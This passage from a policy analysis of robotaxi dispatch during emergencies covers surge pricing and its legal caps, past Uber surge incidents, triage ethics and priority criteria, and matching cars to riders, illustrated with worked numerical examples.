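| 100 | 2 | 24 | 176 | 706 |
| 25 | 4 | 58 | 217 | 868 |
| 4 | 10 | 118 | 178 | 710 |
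| 1 | 20 | 171 | 128 | 513 |

Using idle cars adds rides up to a point. After that, extra requests only make cars drive farther to pick up riders. With four idle cars, the fleet completes about as many rides as it does with 100, but riders wait five times as long for a car.

Castillo and colleagues used Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017 to compare half-hours with similar numbers of drivers. Completed trips began to fall once expected pickup times passed about five minutes, most clearly when relatively few drivers were working. More riders also cancelled. Knoepfle, a coauthor, worked for Uber, but the mechanism behind the decline follows from geometry and doesn't depend on the company's data.

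The work also gives control rooms a warning sign, the ratio of idle cars to cars driving to pickups. If cars are scattered as in the example, the fleet loses rides once this ratio falls below one half. In Manhattan, the threshold was between a quarter and a half. A dispatcher already has both counts, so it can raise an alarm before waits become extreme.

Setting fares too low should harm a robotaxi fleet's service less than it would harm Uber's. When Uber's drivers spend their time on long pickups, they earn less and some go home, which makes the shortage worse. In the Manhattan model, setting fares 30% below the best level reduced the total benefit to riders, drivers and the company by 41%, while setting them 30% above it reduced it by less than 4%. Part of that difference comes from drivers leaving, which wouldn't happen in a robotaxi fleet.

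### Limiting the drive to a pickup

An operator can prevent a wild goose chase without raising fares by refusing to send cars to pickups more than, say, four minutes away. Riders who are too far from any free car wait in a queue until a car finishes a trip nearby.

Suppose 100 people are waiting across the same service area. A car that has just dropped somebody off is on average two minutes from the nearest of them. All 300 cars can stay busy, and at 17 minutes per ride, the fleet completes 1,059 rides an hour. That is more than in any row of the table, because a long queue gives each free car a choice of nearby riders. The operator also needs to guarantee a minimum of service to districts where few trips end.

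Castillo and colleagues considered such a limit but preferred surge pricing, partly for commercial reasons. Uber's riders like to see a car heading towards them as soon as they request one, and those who have to queue may open a competitor's app. These objections are weak in a disaster, when competitors have run out of cars too. Uber already had a limit of about twenty minutes, but used it only to prevent extreme matches. The version of their paper published in 2025, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, also acknowledges that some changes to matching can avoid the problem.

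A pickup limit keeps cars productive, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who want a ride. Higher fares can, though in a mass emergency they might have to be absurdly high. The estimates that Castillo and colleagues use imply that a 1% rise in the fare cuts requests by roughly half a percent. If that held at any price, halving requests would require four times the fare. Cutting them to a tenth would require a hundred times the fare, or $2,000 for a $20 ride. The estimates come from ordinary price rises that lasted minutes, and people fleeing a fire would probably be less sensitive to the fare.

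### The New York agreement

Uber's fares rose steeply in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and critics accused it of price gouging. In July 2014, Uber settled the dispute by agreeing with the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap its emergency fares, and said it would adopt a similar policy nationally (Snyder, 2014, *Emergency in New York?*). According to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, the agreement ran for three years, and the law behind it dated from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were climbing.

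That law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" during "abnormal disruptions of the market", as VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* explains. A computer needs a number to apply that standard, and the agreement set out how to calculate one. Uber would take its prices from the previous 60 days, exclude the three highest, each from a different day, and charge no more than the highest remaining price.

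Suppose the four most expensive of the 60 days before a storm had peaks of 4.2, 3.9, 3.5 and 2.8 times the normal fare. Uber leaves out the three highest, so the cap is 2.8, and a ride that normally costs $20 can cost up to $56. If one of the other days had peaked at 4.0, the cap would be 3.5.

The cap therefore depends on how busy the city has recently been, not on how bad the emergency is. In New York, it was 2.8 times the normal fare during the January 2015 blizzard (The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*) and 3.5 times during Winter Storm Jonas a year later (Digital Trends' *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*).

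Two details matter to anyone copying the formula. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* specifies that the three excluded prices come from different days. Without that condition, Uber could exclude three prices from one expensive evening and barely lower the cap. VentureBeat says the comparison is with days that had no emergency, which prevents a company from using high fares in one storm to justify high fares in the next.

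Legal limits on price increases differ between states, and many apply only after an official declaration. California Penal Code section 396 generally limits increases to 10% for listed goods and services during a declared emergency. The list includes transportation, but the definition refers to moving or storing property, so it is unclear whether the limit covers robotaxi rides. An operator should apply its own fare rule whether or not the law covers its rides, and without waiting for a declaration.

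### Sydney, London and Brooklyn

In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Uber's software raised fares as people rushed to leave. In *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), Uber admits it was wrong not to stop the increase immediately. It refunded the higher fares and made rides out of the centre free, at its own expense. It also promised to work on a worldwide policy.

Uber took almost an hour to turn off surge pricing on the night of the London Bridge attack in June 2017, according to *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017). By then, one rider had posted a fare of 2.1 times normal. Uber said it acted as soon as it heard about the attack, and it made rides from the affected area free.

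By the time of the Brooklyn subway shooting in April 2022, Uber had a round-the-clock security centre and a policy of capping fares immediately in major emergencies. Fares near the station still jumped. Davalos (2022), in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*, reports that both companies then turned off surge pricing in that part of Brooklyn. Uber also capped fares across the city and offered refunds.

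The companies became better prepared, but in all three cities their software raised fares before staff intervened. Refunds only partly fix this, because someone who saw a high fare and decided to walk has nothing to claim back. A robotaxi operator should therefore turn off surge pricing automatically whenever an emergency threshold restricts service or police send an emergency geofence message. It should also do so in the surrounding streets, where people will be looking for a ride. A false alarm would cost the company only a few minutes of higher fares.

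The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes a 2023 agreement that gives Uber's security centre a direct contact in the state's Transport Management Centre, to speed up the response when trains fail. Uber limits surge pricing during these failures and keeps the limit until other transport is available and demand falls. The agreement still allows some surge pricing because drivers need a reason to work in the affected area. A robotaxi operator should set up a similar direct contact, but it has no drivers to attract and so does not need the remaining surge pricing.

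### Is there still a case for surge pricing?

Waymo uses surge pricing, although it has no drivers to attract. The Verge's *Surge pricing, the scourge of ridehailing, is evolving for the robotaxi era* quotes a spokesman who said in 2025 that higher prices may reduce demand and keep waits reasonable. Harry Campbell, a former Uber driver who runs a publication about robotaxis, thinks that isn't a good justification, because the company can't add more vehicles. A surge could still be useful if it moved cars to where people need them or identified the people who need them most.

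A robotaxi dispatcher can send cars from quiet districts to busy ones without raising fares, whereas Uber has to persuade its drivers to move. The operator also doesn't need fares to find out where demand is highest, because it can see where the requests are coming from.

The argument for raising fares is better where robotaxis and human drivers serve the same app. The Verge describes a proposal by the investor Reilly Brennan in which robotaxis cover ordinary demand and higher fares bring out human drivers at peak times. This could add cars in an emergency, but the platform can pay those drivers a bonus without charging riders more. A government that wants drivers to head towards a flood could pay for the bonus.

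The claim that price reveals urgency has some merit, because people who urgently need to leave will usually pay more than they would for a routine trip. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, told The Verge that surge pricing lets people who really need a trip get one, at a cost. He also acknowledged that it gives more rides to the wealthy than to the poor.

Price is a better guide to which trips are urgent when what people will pay depends more on urgency than on wealth. Suppose 1,000 people request rides when only 500 are available, and 200 of the requested trips are urgent. In both columns of this invented example, people will pay three times as much for an urgent trip as for a non-urgent one, and only the income gap differs.

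| Riders | Number | Will pay, large income gap | Will pay, small income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off, urgent trip | 100 | $180 | $90 |
| Well off, routine trip | 400 | $60 | $30 |
| Poor, urgent trip | 100 | $45 | $45 |
| Poor, routine trip | 400 | $15 | $15 |

With the large income gap, the 500 highest bidders are all well off. They include 100 of the 200 people with urgent trips, about as many as a lottery would serve. With the small gap, everyone with an urgent trip gets a ride. Price can therefore be a good guide to urgency in a town where people have similar incomes, and no better than chance in a very unequal city.

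Castillo and colleagues modeled willingness to pay with the same shape as the distribution of US incomes, and their measure of benefit includes what riders will pay. By that measure, a rich person's trip to a restaurant can count for more than a poor person's escape from a fire. This may be acceptable for comparing ordinary evenings, but it can't determine who should leave first in a disaster. A fare also can't reflect a danger the rider doesn't know about, such as a fire approaching from behind a hill.

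Autonomous fleets avoid some surge-pricing problems that come from drivers' incentives. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) shows that drivers can profit by switching off their apps together until fares rise. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) shows that multiplying drivers' pay during a surge can give them a reason to refuse short trips. But a robotaxi operator controls both the fare and the number of cars on the road, so it could create a shortage on its own and profit from it.

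Competition normally limits a fleet operator's power to raise fares. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, points out that people who find Uber or Lyft too expensive can take a taxi, use public transport or drive. The article warns that this protection will weaken if robotaxis displace those alternatives. A disaster can also remove several of them in an hour. Smith and Wansley want regulators to require fares that are transparent and don't depend on who the rider is.

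### What Waymo's riders pay now

Waymo's *Trip pricing* page tells riders that fares depend partly on demand and on the availability of cars near the pickup and drop-off points. On another page, Waymo says prices may be higher at busy times, such as nights and weekends, to help manage requests. Neither page mentions an exception for emergencies. Waymo may have an internal rule, but riders and city officials can't plan around one they haven't seen. The company should publish what it will charge in an emergency, when the emergency fare begins and who can end it.

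Waymo also sells some riders a better place in the queue. In June, Waymo (2026) announced an invitation-only membership called Premier, initially for selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. For $29.99 a month, members get "prioritized matching", five free cancellations a month and 10% of each fare back as credit, or more at busy times.

Members' priority for rides could matter more than the fare in an emergency. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them members, request rides and only 50 rides are available. If the members go first, only 30 of the other 80 people get a ride, or 37.5% instead of the 50% expected without priority. The extra credit also encourages members to travel when cars are scarcest. Waymo should suspend both benefits in an emergency and say so in the membership terms, so that nobody pays for the service expecting to be evacuated first.

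### Comparing four fare rules

The operator can let fares surge freely, cap the surge, keep the normal fare and make people queue, or give free rides that a government pays for. In this invented example, 300 cars provide 2,700 rides in six hours, and people would request 5,400 at the normal fare of $20. The assumptions are that requests respond to price as in the earlier calculation and that the government pays the normal fare for each free ride.

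| Fare rule | Rider pays | Put off by the fare | Ask but get no ride | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped surge | $80 | 2,700 | 0 | $216,000 |
| Surge capped at 2.8 | $56 | 2,173 | 527 | $151,200 |
| Normal fare with a queue | $20 | 0 | 2,700 | $54,000 |
| Free, government pays | $0 | 0 | 2,700 or more | $54,000 |

The fleet provides the same 2,700 rides under every fare rule, as long as the operator limits pickup distances so that cars don't waste time driving empty to distant riders. The fare affects only who goes without a ride and who pays. Uncapped surge pricing makes the shortage seem to disappear because the people it prices out never request a ride.

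A capped surge is a poor compromise for a robotaxi fleet. If requests were ten times the number of rides, a fare of 2.8 times normal would still leave about six requests for each ride. Riders would pay nearly triple and still have to queue. A capped surge made more sense for Uber, which needed to give drivers some incentive to work.

In the example, uncapped surge brings in an extra $162,000. If a robotaxi costs $100,000, that buys fewer than two spare cars for a fleet of 300, so a company would have a weak case for high emergency fares as a way to pay for spare cars. A city that wants spare capacity should pay for it directly, or require it, as Smith and Wansley propose.

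The economic argument against banning surge pricing altogether is stronger. Castillo and colleagues calculate that a company forced to charge one fare all week would set it high enough to cope with the busiest hours. That fare was higher than the best varying fare in all but seven of the hours they studied. But a rule that applies only a few days a year gives the company little reason to raise its fares on the other days.

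In any emergency, the operator should therefore charge the normal fare and queue riders by default. It must then decide who goes first by some rule other than money. The normal fare should exclude any surge, even one already in effect when the emergency began.

Free rides are better once officials order people to leave, because even a $20 fare may stop people without money or a working card. Free rides also attract people who could have walked or driven. The operator can limit this by making rides free only out of the danger area or from official pickup points, much as Uber limited its offer in Sydney to people leaving the centre. At the normal fare, the government's bill in the example is $54,000, or $10 per person if each car carries two people. The city and the operator should agree on the payment beforehand so they don't have to negotiate while people are waiting.

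After an event where nobody is in danger, such as a concert or fireworks show, the operator can rely more on prices. Even then, discounts are fairer than surcharges. The operator could offer $10 off to anyone who will wait an hour or walk to a pickup point outside the jam. Templeton suggests discounts for sharing with strangers, which would add capacity as well as reduce demand. If the average car carried three people instead of two, the same fleet would move 50% more people.

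Other charges need emergency rules too. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route and doesn't charge more for detours, so road closures shouldn't make a trip more expensive. But changing the destination can change the price, and riders who cancel late or miss their car may have to pay a fee. The operator should waive these charges when a police order or blocked road is the cause. If a card payment fails because the bank or phone network is down, the operator should let the rider travel and pay later.

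## Deciding who goes first

When every rider pays the normal fare, the operator needs a way other than price to choose between them. Emergency medicine has the most experience with such choices. Crews at a train crash triage the injured, sorting them by need and likely benefit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American states and hospitals wrote rules for who would get a ventilator if there were too few.

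### How field triage works

A hospital and a fire department in California developed the widely used START method (simple triage and rapid treatment) in 1983. A responder asks everyone who can walk to move aside and marks them green. Among the rest, anyone who does not breathe after the responder opens their airway is marked black, for dead. Anyone who breathes very fast, has poor circulation or can't follow a simple command is marked red, for immediate treatment. Everyone else is marked yellow and can wait. Each assessment takes about 30 seconds.

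Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) compared nine triage systems in *Mass Casualty Triage*, found too little evidence for any of them, and proposed a national guideline called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). Responders begin with voice commands, then go first to people who lie still or are bleeding heavily, next to those who can wave, and last to those who can walk. They stop heavy bleeding and open airways before they assign a category.

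SALT adds a grey category, "expectant", for people who will probably die even with the help available. The flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* assigns patients to it based on whether they are "likely to survive given current resources", so an injury classed as red when sixteen ambulances are available can be grey when there are only four. Lerner and colleagues describe the goal as changing from the best outcome for each patient to the most good for the greatest number.

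Triage often puts patients in the wrong category. After a 2002 train crash, START put 48% of 132 patients in the right category and 49% in one that was too urgent. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* cites a study of 100 trauma patients in which 12% were ranked too high and 33% too low. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* describes a field simulation in which two newer tools got about 80% right. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri et al., 2025) found no system that is best everywhere, and most of the comparisons it drew on were simulations.

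Trained people looking at a patient get the triage category wrong between a fifth and half of the time. An app that asks three questions is unlikely to do better, so a dispatcher should use a few broad categories rather than a finely graded score. Ranking too many people as urgent is also harmful, because they use up help that others need more. *Management of mass casualty incidents* cites evidence that overrating and underrating urgency are both associated with higher mortality among the critically injured.

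SALT sorts people into categories but does not settle who leaves first within a category, which is a dispatcher's main question. Lerner and colleagues say this needs more work. They also warn that people with minor injuries often make their own way to the nearest hospital and fill it before the badly injured arrive. Robotaxis could make this worse. After an attack, the operator should ask the ambulance service which hospitals have room and send riders with minor injuries there.

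### Numbers, danger, lotteries and queues

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) distinguishes incomplete principles from flawed ones. An incomplete principle leaves out something important, which a second principle can supply. A flawed principle takes account of something irrelevant, such as wealth, and makes any system that includes it flawed too.

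They consider saving the most lives a sound but incomplete principle, since it is better to save five people than one, other things being equal. The philosopher John Taurek disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose a drug can save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek might flip a coin to give everyone the same chance, because each of the six stands to lose one life and nobody suffers five deaths.

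Part of Taurek's case rests on what people may do when they have a personal stake, such as saving one person instead of several because the one is a friend. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks why the same should hold for an outsider. A man may perhaps save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a bystander choosing between the two has no personal stake to justify saving the arm. A robotaxi operator is a bystander in this sense, so this part of Taurek's argument gives it little reason to disregard how many people it could save.

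The appeal to equal chances is harder to dismiss. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal and the good can't be divided, a lottery comes closest to doing this. But Broome weighs this fairness against the lives lost. A coin toss between one person and five saves three on average, two fewer than saving the five, and he thinks that loss is too great. Rob Lawlor takes a similar position in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* and would toss a coin between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

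A dispatcher can compromise between giving each party an equal chance and carrying the most people by holding a lottery with one ticket per traveller. If a family of four and a person alone need the same car, the family wins 80% of the time and the person alone 20%. The car then carries 3.4 people on average, compared with 2.5 if a coin toss decided and four if the family always went first.

Taurek did accept saving the greater number when the people concerned had agreed to it. In his example, islanders buy a boat together and are later threatened by a volcano. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) explains why they would agree. If people move around unpredictably and 80 of 100 end up at one end of the island, each had an 80% chance of being among them, so each would have wanted the captain to go to the larger group. This is a good reason to publish a dispatch rule before an emergency.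 The reasoning doesn't work for everyone, though, because homes stay where they are, and someone who lives alone at the end of a valley road knows that she will be in the smaller group every time.

Helping those in greatest danger first is a form of "sickest first", a rule that Persad and colleagues call inherently flawed. It can give a liver to somebody who will die anyway, and it neglects people who are healthier now but will be just as ill later. They acknowledge, however, that the rule makes sense when scarcity is temporary. A robotaxi, unlike a transplanted liver, can be used again, perhaps within 40 minutes. If a fire will reach one street in half an hour and another in three hours, the car can serve the first street, return and serve the second. This argument for serving the most endangered first fails if the road will close before the car gets back.

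Most queues are first come, first served. Persad and colleagues reject this rule because it favours people who are well informed, well connected and quick. In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) defend it within limits. They argue that waiting does not in itself give anyone a right to anything, but that a queue lets an allocator start immediately without knowing who else will ask. It is also about as fair as a lottery if people have similar claims and an equal chance of joining early. Those chances are far from equal in a blackout, when some phones have a signal and others don't. The order of requests is therefore acceptable only for choosing between riders whose need is similar.

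The public seems to like lotteries less than ethicists do. *Lottery or Triage?* cites an influential 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random selection between patients with similar prospects. Members of the public who discussed triage at length in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* found a lottery inappropriate for people's lives. They preferred first come, first served, but then began to worry that better-off people would reach the hospital sooner. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of such studies, found weak support for either method.

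Lotteries work in practice. In December 2021, a Pennsylvania health system with 35 hospitals expected 450 doses of a Covid drug, enough for less than 1% of eligible patients. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how the system allocated them by a weighted lottery, which gives everyone a chance but some people better odds.

### Priority for essential workers

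Persad and colleagues allow priority for people whose work saves others, but only in some public health emergencies. They warn that people will exploit such a rule, as student deferments from military service showed, and that deciding who is useful can require demeaning inquiries.

*Reciprocity and Resources* (2021) gives two arguments for putting health workers first in a pandemic. One is that society owes something to people who took risks for it, and the other is that priority might encourage them to come to work and help them return after an illness. *Who will receive the last ventilator* (2021) argues against such priority for ventilators. The argument about returning to work is weak in this case because a nurse who needs a ventilator will not be back on the ward for weeks, if ever.

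A ride can put a nurse on the ward within half an hour, so the practical argument for giving health workers priority is stronger for robotaxis than it was for ventilators. It covers only trips to work, because nobody's treatment depends on the trip home, however admirable the nurse's work was.

### What the pandemic rules got wrong about disability

Washington State recommended reserving palliative care for patients with, among other things, a loss of "physical ability" and "cognition", according to *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*. Disability organisations protested to the federal government. The civil rights office of the federal health department replied that hospitals must not deny care because of stereotypes or judgments about a person's quality of life or worth. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* reports that the office said civil rights laws protect people from "ruthless utilitarianism".

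Rules that didn't mention disability were the less visible problem. In a survey of hospital ventilator protocols cited in *No protocol and no liability*, 38.5% gave lower priority to patients who would use more resources, and only 26.9% said disability should not decide priority. State rules did better, with about two thirds explicitly excluding disability and similar factors from consideration, according to *Health Risks and Consequences of a COVID-19 Infection for People with Disabilities*.

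*Valuing lives* explains why a criterion such as length of treatment can still discriminate. A disabled patient may need more time on a ventilator to get the same benefit, and can argue that the extra time is a reasonable adjustment. The law on this is unsettled, and the argument gets weaker as the extra time grows.

Boarding time raises the same issue for a robotaxi. If a normal cycle takes 40 minutes and a rider with a walker needs six more to get in and out, the car makes 13% fewer trips per hour. A program that only maximises throughput will learn to leave such riders until last, even though nobody designed it to consider disability. The operator should therefore keep boarding time out of the ranking and accept the small loss of throughput.

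The ranking policy should also list the factors it must ignore. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* quotes rules for allocating a Covid drug that rule out considering disability, ability to pay, "social value" and age in itself. Persad and colleagues would disagree about age, since their preferred system favours younger people who have not yet lived a full life. That is a serious position on transplants, but it fits rides badly because an 80-year-old who can't walk to a bus usually needs the car more than a 30-year-old who can.

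Staff can discriminate regardless of what the written exclusions say. In interviews reported in *Inequitable care delivery toward COVID-19 positive people of color*, people described health workers who skipped critical care because they thought disabled patients' lives were less worth living. An operator whose staff take requests by phone should compare how those staff rank disabled and non-disabled callers with similar needs.

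### Where a ride differs from a ventilator

An operator shares a hospital's basic problem, since it has too little of something it can't divide and must choose quickly with poor information. But a patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will usually die, while a person who doesn't get a robotaxi may drive, walk or leave with a neighbour. The value of sending a car now therefore depends on what would happen otherwise:

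benefit of going now = people in the party × (risk to each if they wait for the next car − risk to each if they leave now)

Someone can be in great danger and gain little from the car, for instance because their own is in the drive.

The benefit of a ride can also change within minutes. A heart patient's need for a transplant usually changes little from hour to hour, but a change of wind can make a routine trip the most urgent one in the city. Lerner and colleagues say that SALT works only when all the casualties are at one scene at one time. Ride requests arrive from many places over many hours, so the dispatcher has to rerank the waiting riders whenever the hazard map changes.

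A missing response can do more harm in an app than in triage by a clinician, because the clinician can look at the patient and the app has only a location and some answers. In SALT triage, a deaf person who doesn't react to shouted commands is assessed too early, which wastes a minute. A rider who skips an app's question about medical need may end up at the back of the queue. If a rider in the danger area leaves an important question unanswered, the dispatcher should treat the answer as unknown and have a person call.

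A robotaxi operator should not use an "expectant" triage category. If its cars can't reach someone in time, it should immediately pass the request to the rescue services and tell the rider it has done so.

### Criteria a dispatcher can use

Five criteria cover most of what these principles require. Operators must be able to get the evidence for each one quickly, and each will lead them to misjudge some people more than others.

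| Criterion | Best evidence | Likely false claim | Privacy limit | Whom it misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the hazard | Pickup point on a live hazard map | A pickup point set inside the zone by someone outside it | Use the pickup point, not the phone's past movements | Districts that get warnings late |
| No other way to leave | The rider's answer, plus bus times | Hiding a car | Don't search vehicle records | Owners who can't reach or drive their car |
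| Medical dependence | Registration beforehand, or a call from the clinic | Inventing or exaggerating a need | Ask for the deadline, not the diagnosis | People with no papers, or unwilling to ask for help |
| Party size | A headcount at the car | Claiming four and arriving alone | Store the number, not the images | People who live alone, and households too big for one car |
| Essential work | A single-use code from the employer | Using the code for another trip | The employer confirms only the shift | Home carers and others without a large employer |

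To judge exposure, the dispatcher should compare the time until the hazard arrives with the time the next car needs to reach people and get them clear. If a fire is 70 minutes away from a family and the next car needs 50 minutes, the margin is 20 minutes. Because fires are unpredictable, any margin under 30 minutes should probably count as urgent. The hazard map should not rely on official orders alone. In the Eaton Fire, a dispatcher that waited for the late order would have ranked the people in greatest danger last.

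One question can establish whether people have another way to leave: "Can everyone in your party leave within 30 minutes without this car?" It identifies people who own a car but can't reach it or are too ill to drive, without separate questions about fuel, licences and garage doors.

Priority for medically dependent riders should depend mostly on how long they can go without treatment or supplies. Dialysis patients typically have treatment three times a week, so most can wait some hours but not several days. A person with two hours of oxygen left has to reach a new supply within that time. Anyone who needs care during the trip needs an ambulance, so the app should connect them to 911 instead of moving them up the queue.

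Employers can verify essential work more easily than the operator can. A hospital that is short of twelve nurses could issue twelve priority codes, which would limit abuse and spare staff from photographing their badges. The city's emergency centre should issue codes to people without a large employer, such as a carer whose client can't get out of bed alone.

### How much checking is worthwhile

A priority rule can help the people it is meant for even if, as operators may worry, many others lie to benefit from it. Suppose 1,050 riders are waiting, 50 of them with an urgent medical need, and 100 others falsely claim one. If the operator asks for documents, 90 of the false claims fail, but so do 20 of the genuine ones, because those riders have no papers with them. The table shows how many of the 50 get one of the available rides when the dispatcher chooses at random within each group.

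| Rides available | No priority | Believe every claim | Documents only | Documents first, then other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 5 | 33 | 31 | 41 |
| 150 | 7 | 50 | 32 | 50 |

Accepting every claim to priority is far better than giving no one priority, even though two thirds of the claims are false. Documents help most when rides are very scarce, but with more than about 93 rides, turning away everyone without them does more harm than good. The operator does best by serving people with documented claims first and then accepting the remaining claims. Most of the documents should come from assistance registries or earlier registration in the app, because nobody should have to photograph a prescription during an emergency.

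The approach in the last column still disadvantages people without documents. With 100 rides, everyone whose documents pass gets a car, compared with 55% of the others who claim a need. A short phone call can correct some of this if the operator has enough staff. Checks after the event can also deter lying, but the operator should not ban riders who misjudged their danger in good faith. It should delete medical answers once it has finished the checks.

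### A default order

A workable rule needs only three groups:

1. Riders who have no other way to go and for whom the hazard or a medical deadline will probably arrive before the next car can help.
2. Other riders in the threatened area who have no other way to leave, and essential workers with a code.
3. Everyone else.

Within each group, the dispatcher should draw lots among the requests from the first ten minutes, with one ticket per traveller, so that people with faster phones don't gain an advantage. Later riders can join the end of their group in order of request. Riders then know roughly where they stand and can decide whether to wait or find another way to travel, which John and Millum count among a queue's main advantages.

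### One car and four requests

A wildfire is approaching a town at 6:15 p.m. One robotaxi is free, and the next will be free in about 40 minutes. Four parties want the car. The risks in the table are invented. The last column shows how many more serious injuries or deaths waiting for the next car would cause in 1,000 such cases.

| Request | Asked at | Distance from fire | Situation | Extra harm from waiting |
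|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of four | 6:02 | 4 km | No car | 12 |
| Couple | 6:08 | 1 km | Car in the drive | 2 |
| Nurse | 6:11 | 9 km | No car; emergency department is short-staffed | 5, among patients |
| Dialysis patient | 6:14 | 7 km | No car; last slot at a working clinic starts at 7:00 | 40 |

The rules produce four different winners or ties at the top:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
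|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of request | Family | Couple | Nurse | Dialysis patient |
| Nearest the fire | Couple | Family | Dialysis patient | Nurse |
| Largest party | Family | Couple | Nurse and dialysis patient tie | |
| Greatest personal risk from waiting | Dialysis patient | Family | Couple | Nurse |
| Fewest people harmed | Dialysis patient | Family | Nurse | Couple |
| Essential work | Nurse | The others tie | | |

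A lottery with one ticket per party gives each of the four parties a 25% chance of going first. With one ticket per traveller, the family of four has a 50% chance, the couple 25%, and the nurse and the dialysis patient 12.5% each.

Under the default order, the car goes to the dialysis patient, the only one whose deadline falls before the next car can help. If the clinic is near the hospital, the nurse can share the ride. The family gets the next car, and the operator tells the couple to drive away now and tells them which road is open.

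This result depends on when the last dialysis slot is and whether the couple's car starts. If the last slot were at 9:00, the patient could take the next car and the family should go first, even though the patient's health would be the same. If the couple's car won't start, the harm from leaving them rises from 2 to 100, which puts them ahead of everybody. On these numbers, they should get the robotaxi if the chance that their car won't start exceeds about 39%. A half-minute phone call to ask whether the engine is running is therefore worth making before the robotaxi sets off.

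### Paying members and frequent riders

Waymo gives Premier members priority for cars, and its membership terms call this an "always-on" feature that works automatically on every trip (Waymo, 2026). The terms mention no exception for emergencies, but they let Waymo suspend the benefits at any time.

Members can argue for keeping their priority because they paid for it, and John and Millum hold that an allocator who sets up a queue takes on an obligation to follow its rules. But that obligation depends on the queue being reasonably just, and a queue that sells places out of a burning district is not. Suspending priority would break no promise, since the terms already allow it, and a refund would cost the company about a dollar per member per day.

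Priority for frequent riders is slightly harder to judge. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Debuts $30 Invite-Only Membership With Faster Pickups*, the membership targets heavy users and pays for itself at about four rides a week. Some people who ride that often have probably given up their cars, so frequent use is weak evidence that a rider has no other way to leave. Asking people directly whether they have another way to leave gives better evidence, and it doesn't favour a commuter with two cars at home over a neighbour who can rarely afford a ride.

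### When a more urgent request arrives

Suppose a robotaxi is on its way to a rider in the third group when someone in the first group asks for a car. Diverting it may save a life, but it also breaks a commitment. Justice Everywhere's *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent* argues that taking a ventilator away from a patient differs from not providing one, because it overturns an earlier decision that may have been fair, but that saving more lives can sometimes justify this. Diverting a car calls for further caution because the waiting rider may have let the last bus leave or turned down a lift.

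How strong the rider's claim is should depend on how far the trip has got. The thresholds below are proposals.

| Stage | Default |
|---|---|
| Rider aboard | Finish the trip; pick up another person only if the rider agrees and the detour is safe |
| Car at the pickup point or within three minutes of it | Keep the match |
| Car farther away | Divert it only for a rider in the first group, only from a rider in a lower group, and only if no other car can arrive in time |

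A displaced rider should move to the front of their own group, and the dispatcher should not displace them again. The app should tell them immediately, and a person should call if they don't respond, since they may be waiting outside in the smoke for a car that is no longer coming.

The operator should also explain in advance that a match is provisional until the car is three minutes away. John and Millum point out that shoppers resent someone who pushes in front of them but accept an express checkout that also lets others go first, because it is part of the shop's known rules.

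Frequent diversions would keep cars driving around without passengers. If the dispatcher diverts more than, say, one car in twenty, the first group has probably become too broad, and the duty manager should tighten its criteria.

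## Assigning vehicles: throughput against fairness

A priority rule ranks the people waiting, but the dispatcher still has to choose which car fetches whom. If four families have the same priority, a car could spend an hour fetching one from a remote area or use that hour to carry the other three from a nearby district. To choose, the dispatcher needs an objective, which is a quantity to maximize when it assigns cars to riders. The choice of objective can determine whether a whole district gets any cars.

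### The assignment problem

In each round of matching, the dispatcher has a list of free cars, a list of requests and an estimated travel time for every pair. It gives each pair of car i and request j a score, a(i, j), which might be higher for an urgent request and lower for a long pickup. It then sets x(i, j) to 1 for the pairs it chooses and to 0 for the rest, so as to

maximise the sum of a(i, j) × x(i, j)

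Each request can get at most one car, each car can take at most one new request per round, and the party must fit in the car's free seats. The dispatcher also excludes pairs that break a hard limit, such as a route through a geofence, a trip the battery can't complete, or a pickup so distant that the car would waste too much time driving there empty. *RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way and adds a dummy request that lets a car wait.

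The dispatcher solves this problem every few seconds and carries unmatched requests over to the next round. Alonso-Mora and colleagues described an early version in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (2017), calculating that 3,000 shared four-seat cars could serve 98% of New York's taxi demand with an average wait of 2.8 minutes. With that much capacity, matching mostly affects how long people wait, but in a mass emergency it affects who gets a ride at all.

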